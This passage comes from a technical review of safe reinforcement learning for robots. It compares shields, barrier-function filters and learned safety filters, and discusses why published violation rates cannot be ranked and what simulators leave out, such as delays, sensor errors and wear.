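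| Constrained reinforcement learning | Violation cost and a budget | In the training objective | None during training; an average near the budget if training succeeds | One network evaluation | Humanoid with 19 joints | A humanoid policy trained for safety, with frequent violations |

Stronger guarantees generally require more prior knowledge, a pattern that also appears in the overview by Schoellig and colleagues. Model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward and a definition of the states and actions, but it has no safety guarantee of its own. A Gaussian process can support probabilistic guarantees, but an engineer has to choose a suitable prior and noise model. SafeCARL uses regression on a fixed list of functions, and Schoellig and colleagues warn that the uncertainty estimates from this kind of regression become overconfident if the functions fit the real dynamics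 poorly.

The largest robots have the weakest guarantees. *FAITH* (2026) uses a learned filter on a humanoid with 29 joints and states that learning errors and other approximations leave the filter without a formal safety guarantee. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* guarantees safety with high probability throughout learning, but tests its method only on a pendulum and a cart-pole.

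Learned filters do much of their computation during training. *CrossSafe* (2026) presents a filter meant to work on several kinds of robot. Each model took two days to train on one graphics card, and the starting data came from 500 recorded runs, some with collisions. In use, the filter checks actions 25 times a second. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter makes a fixed number of small adjustments to a rejected action, looking for a nearby one that its network rates as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. Fixing the number of adjustments limits the computing time, but the check and the fallback are both learned and can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

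### Why published scores cannot be ranked

Many of these methods have been tested on a cart-pole, but their results are not directly comparable because the studies set different problems. Bastani required the pole to stay within 0.15 radians of upright and gave his shield the dynamics. Eisele and colleagues allowed 0.42 radians but used a track of finite length. Zhou and colleagues limited the cart's position and speed instead, and gave their program a model with the wrong masses.

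The studies also count violations differently. Suppose a robot trains for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps and spends 50 steps outside its limits, all in one episode. Zhou and colleagues would count the whole run as unsafe. Pflueger and Everett, who report the share of episodes with a violation, would get 1%. A count of individual steps would give 0.05%. If the bad episode came first and belonged to the initial data, Eisele and colleagues would not count it. Final tests like those of Goodall and Belardinelli would not include it either.

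The definition of a violation can also vary. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the safety requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else is not a violation by the robot. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but a robot with no violations may still have been in several collisions.

Experimental details outside the safety method also affect comparisons. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) examines four of them in simulation. A method can gain an advantage simply because researchers spent longer tuning it than the other methods.

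A robot can also have a low collision rate because it hardly moves. A robot that completes 95% of its tasks by itself could have the same collision rate as one that calls a person in half of them. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore ask researchers to report how often a robot falls back on an emergency response. Their robot tries four such responses in order: stop, reverse to an earlier position, plan again with more candidates, and call a person.

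### Comparisons under shared conditions

A fair comparison requires running the methods on the same task with the same information, as Krasowski and colleagues did for masking, replacement and projection. All three recognised unsafe actions with the same kind of safety check, based on a set of states that the robot can always stay within by choosing a suitable action. The experiment therefore tested only how best to change an unsafe action.

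All three methods prevented violations, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Replacement is also comparatively simple to build. Penalizing the learning program whenever the safety check intervened improved performance further, which fits the later results of Markgraf and colleagues and of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. But the tasks were a pendulum and a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, and the safety check did not rely on learned dynamics. The ranking could change on a robot arm, where the set of safe actions has a more complicated shape, or with a check that is sometimes wrong.

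Elnagdi compared constrained learning with shields in three simulated areas where a wheeled robot had to reach goals among randomly placed obstacles. Elnagdi trained each method three times, for a million steps each time. The learner without protection reached the most goals but had many collisions. Two Lagrangian methods, one with a PID controller for the penalty weight, reduced both collisions and the number of goals reached. A fixed shield based on model predictive control had no collisions, but it reached the fewest goals in the two harder areas. The adjustable shield had close to zero collisions and reached more goals than the fixed one.

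These results clearly show the expected trade-off, though the shields had an advantage because they used a model of how the robot moves. The main score was the number of goals divided by the number of collisions, but Elnagdi counted zero collisions as one to avoid dividing by zero. A robot that reached 500 goals without a collision would therefore get the same score as one that reached 500 and crashed once, which is a flaw if the crash could injure someone.

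### Learning on the robot

Hardware tests are much rarer than simulations. Krasowski and colleagues searched 620 papers and found 47 on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees. They mark only a handful of these as including physical experiments. Physical experiments also test different things, depending on whether the robot learns during the test or only executes what it learned elsewhere.

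The most direct evidence for safe exploration comes from robots that learn as they move. The Mini Wheelbot learned to race from 11 minutes of driving, and AutoRally refitted its dynamics network between rounds of laps, but neither experiment tested a shield during learning. Vignola and colleagues report safe exploration on real robots, using constraints that must hold under many sampled models. In July 2026, another group reported training on a one-joint test rig inside a precomputed feasible set. A single joint has only two main state variables, angle and speed, so it avoids the exponential growth that limits grid-based methods on larger robots.

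SafeCARL combines learned dynamics, MPPI exploration and a shield in simulation. Shield-MPPI drove a real car, but its dynamics model stayed fixed. None of the studies covered here shows a physical robot learning its dynamics while exploring with MPPI and a shield, though such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

In Zhong and colleagues' system, MPPI or a similar planner can propose actions, a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a fixed shield removes those that would violate the robot's limits. The learned model cannot override the shield, so a bad prediction can waste time but cannot expand what the shield allows. In 600 simulated episodes of robot manipulation, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than a version with only the shield. The shield needs a conservative model of the robot's shape and movement from the start, and the researchers measured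 task success only in simulation.

Time is one reason for the lack of hardware training. Elnagdi's shielded wheeled robots trained for 25 hours in simulation, which would have taken about 100 hours in reality. A video shows the first, random policies running on the real robots with and without the shield. This is a useful check of the shield at the most dangerous point in training, but Elnagdi considered it impractical to train several real robots from start to finish.

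### Filtering a finished policy

An engineer can also train a policy in simulation, freeze it, and add a shield only when the policy runs on the real robot. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) did this with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Its policy takes a desired position for each foot and computes how to move the joints. The shield changes the desired foot positions without changing the policy.

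The method first simulates the next few footsteps with a full physics model. The robot follows the original plan unless a collision appears, in which case MPPI searches for other footsteps that avoid the obstacles, make progress and stay near the original plan. Each search usually runs three rounds of improvement, and each round simulates 512 variations of five footsteps, at about 150 physics steps per variation. This adds up to roughly 230,000 physics steps per search, so the robot gets a new plan only about three times a second. Meanwhile, the policy continues to control the joints 50 times a second.

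In this system, MPPI is part of the shield. It searches for a safe correction and does not explore, and the robot does not learn from the result.

In cluttered simulations, the filter greatly reduced contact with obstacles, but the robot still touched something in about 30 time steps per episode. Most of these contacts happened because a leg hit an obstacle while swinging or because the policy took an extra step, even though the planned foot positions were safe. Two other filters, which treated the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, allowed more contacts. This suggests that the full physics model was worth the computation it required.

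More computation did not make the robot safer. With one round of improvement, the search took about 110 milliseconds and the robot had 31 steps with contact. With six rounds, the search took 570 milliseconds and the robot had 51 steps with contact. The robot had already moved by the time the better plan was ready. The longer search would probably have done better in an idealised test that paused the world during planning.

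On the real robot, a computer connected by cable took about 200 milliseconds per search with a horizon of six footsteps and 400 with eight. Shirwatkar and colleagues report that all hardware runs succeeded. They assume that the filter has access to the shape and position of every obstacle, and claim no formal guarantee. The tests show that MPPI can work as a filter on a complex robot, but do not establish how often it fails.

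*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives clearer numbers for a different filter, which uses control barrier functions to limit joint positions, speeds and torques and to avoid collisions. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints, a policy already trained with a safe reinforcement learning method broke a limit 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times with it. On a Kinova arm with seven joints, the filter eliminated violations.

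The 92% reduction is large, but 0.80 violations per second is still 48 a minute. Many may have been brief excursions past a joint limit, which are much less serious than falls. Under demanding speed commands, the filter also kept the humanoid running longer by preventing violations that would have shut it down. This is a good reason to keep a filter even after safety-focused training.

A planner can also use learned safety information directly. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes model predictive controllers for a six-joint arm that require some states along the plan, not only the last, to lie in a learned safe set. If the controller later finds no valid plan, it can switch to a safe abort, provided the learned set lies inside a suitable invariant set. In simulation, these controllers had fewer violations than existing methods with similar tracking accuracy and computing time.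 The controllers also ran on hardware.

### Transfer from shielded simulation

The third kind of experiment uses a shield while the policy learns in simulation, then moves the policy to a robot, as in the Bonn multi-robot tests. Three wheeled robots had to move the centre of their formation to a goal without hitting obstacles or each other. Each had its own shield, which simulated the robot's motion and searched for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed. The search penalised being near an obstacle or another robot. No hard constraint ruled out a collision, so the claim of zero collisions is based on the experiments.

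The robots trained faster with the shield. Their average formation error fell below half a metre within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 without it. Elnagdi attributes this largely to the absence of collisions, which would have ended episodes early.

The trained robots then attempted 1,000 simulated trips with obstacles. The table compares them with a standard multi-robot learner, each with and without the shield:

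| Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn policy with shield | 96.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Bonn policy, shield removed | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Standard learner without shield | 51.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| Standard learner with shield | 60.3% | 0% | 39.7% |

The shield prevented collisions for both policies, but it did not make the weaker policy a good one. Many runs that might otherwise have ended in a collision timed out instead.

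Elnagdi tested the Bonn policy on real robots, running it twice from each of five starting arrangements, three times on an S-shaped path and four times among obstacles. It had no collisions in these 17 runs, including those from two arrangements that were not in its training. Even if all the runs were equally difficult, 17 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 16%. The standard learner collided often, but it had no shield and also used a different network, so the hardware comparison does not measure the effect of the shield alone.

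The policy transferred successfully to real robots even though the simulation used a different TurtleBot model from the two used in reality. In simulation, the same policy reached its goal in 99% of trials with three robots and 70% with eight. The remaining trials ran out of time without a collision. Each shield treated neighbouring robots as stationary, so the robots could block each other and all stop moving.

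In other transfer experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept the shield active during five real flights per policy, while the humanoid in CBF-RL ran without one. *FAITH* trains a policy with a learned filter active and demonstrates both on a real Unitree G1. It describes the hardware tests as qualitative and gives no statistics on safety or harm. It also does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delays, which are among the main reasons to test on hardware.

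### What a simulator leaves out

In a simple simulation, the robot knows its exact state and acts on it at once. A real robot needs time to read its sensors, choose an action and start its motors. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop, so it should start to brake 10 m from a wall. If its brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, it travels 2 m before it starts to slow and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A shield can allow for a known delay by predicting where the car will be when the brakes respond. A delay that varies needs an extra margin.

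Sensor data can also be out of date. The humanoid in *FAITH* chose actions 50 times a second, but its laser scanner measured the surroundings only 10 times a second, so up to five actions in a row relied on the same scan. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 cm between scans.

The measured state may be wrong even when it is current. If the car's speed sensor reads 9.5 m/s instead of 10, a shield with a perfect model of the brakes will not brake until about 9 m remain, and the car will hit the wall at 3.1 m/s. Elnagdi tested the effect of random errors on a different safety method, a network that scales down risky actions. Without noise, the simulated robot's final return was 2,571 and its total violation cost over a million training steps was 412. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both its observations and actions, the return fell to 1,510 and the violation cost rose to 849. Real errors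 can be harder to handle, because a badly calibrated sensor is wrong in the same direction every time.

Contact is difficult to simulate because forces change abruptly when a foot or gripper touches something. A small error in a foot's height can determine whether the robot clears an obstacle or trips over it. The Go2 tests avoided much of this difficulty because they were on flat ground with known obstacles. Zhong and colleagues exclude soft obstacles and unexpected loads from their safety claim, and a robot working in a home would encounter both.

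A simulated robot also never wears out unless someone programs it to. Suppose a car records 1,000 stops with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², and another 1,000 after they have worn to 4.5 m/s². A regression that weights all the data equally will estimate 4.75 m/s². A shield that uses this estimate starts braking 10.5 m from the wall, but the car now needs 11.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.3 m/s. The old data make the estimate worse, although more data would normally make a learned model more reliable. Giving old measurements less weight would help, and so would a margin based on recent errors, like the one in SafeCARL, if it grew quickly enough.

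Finally, a simulator can return a robot to its starting position instantly. The Bonn robots trained in two stages of 4,000 episodes each. If a person needed one minute to put real robots back after every episode, the resets alone would take about 133 hours. A shield reduces the number of resets after crashes, but the robots would still need a way to return to the start safely by themselves.
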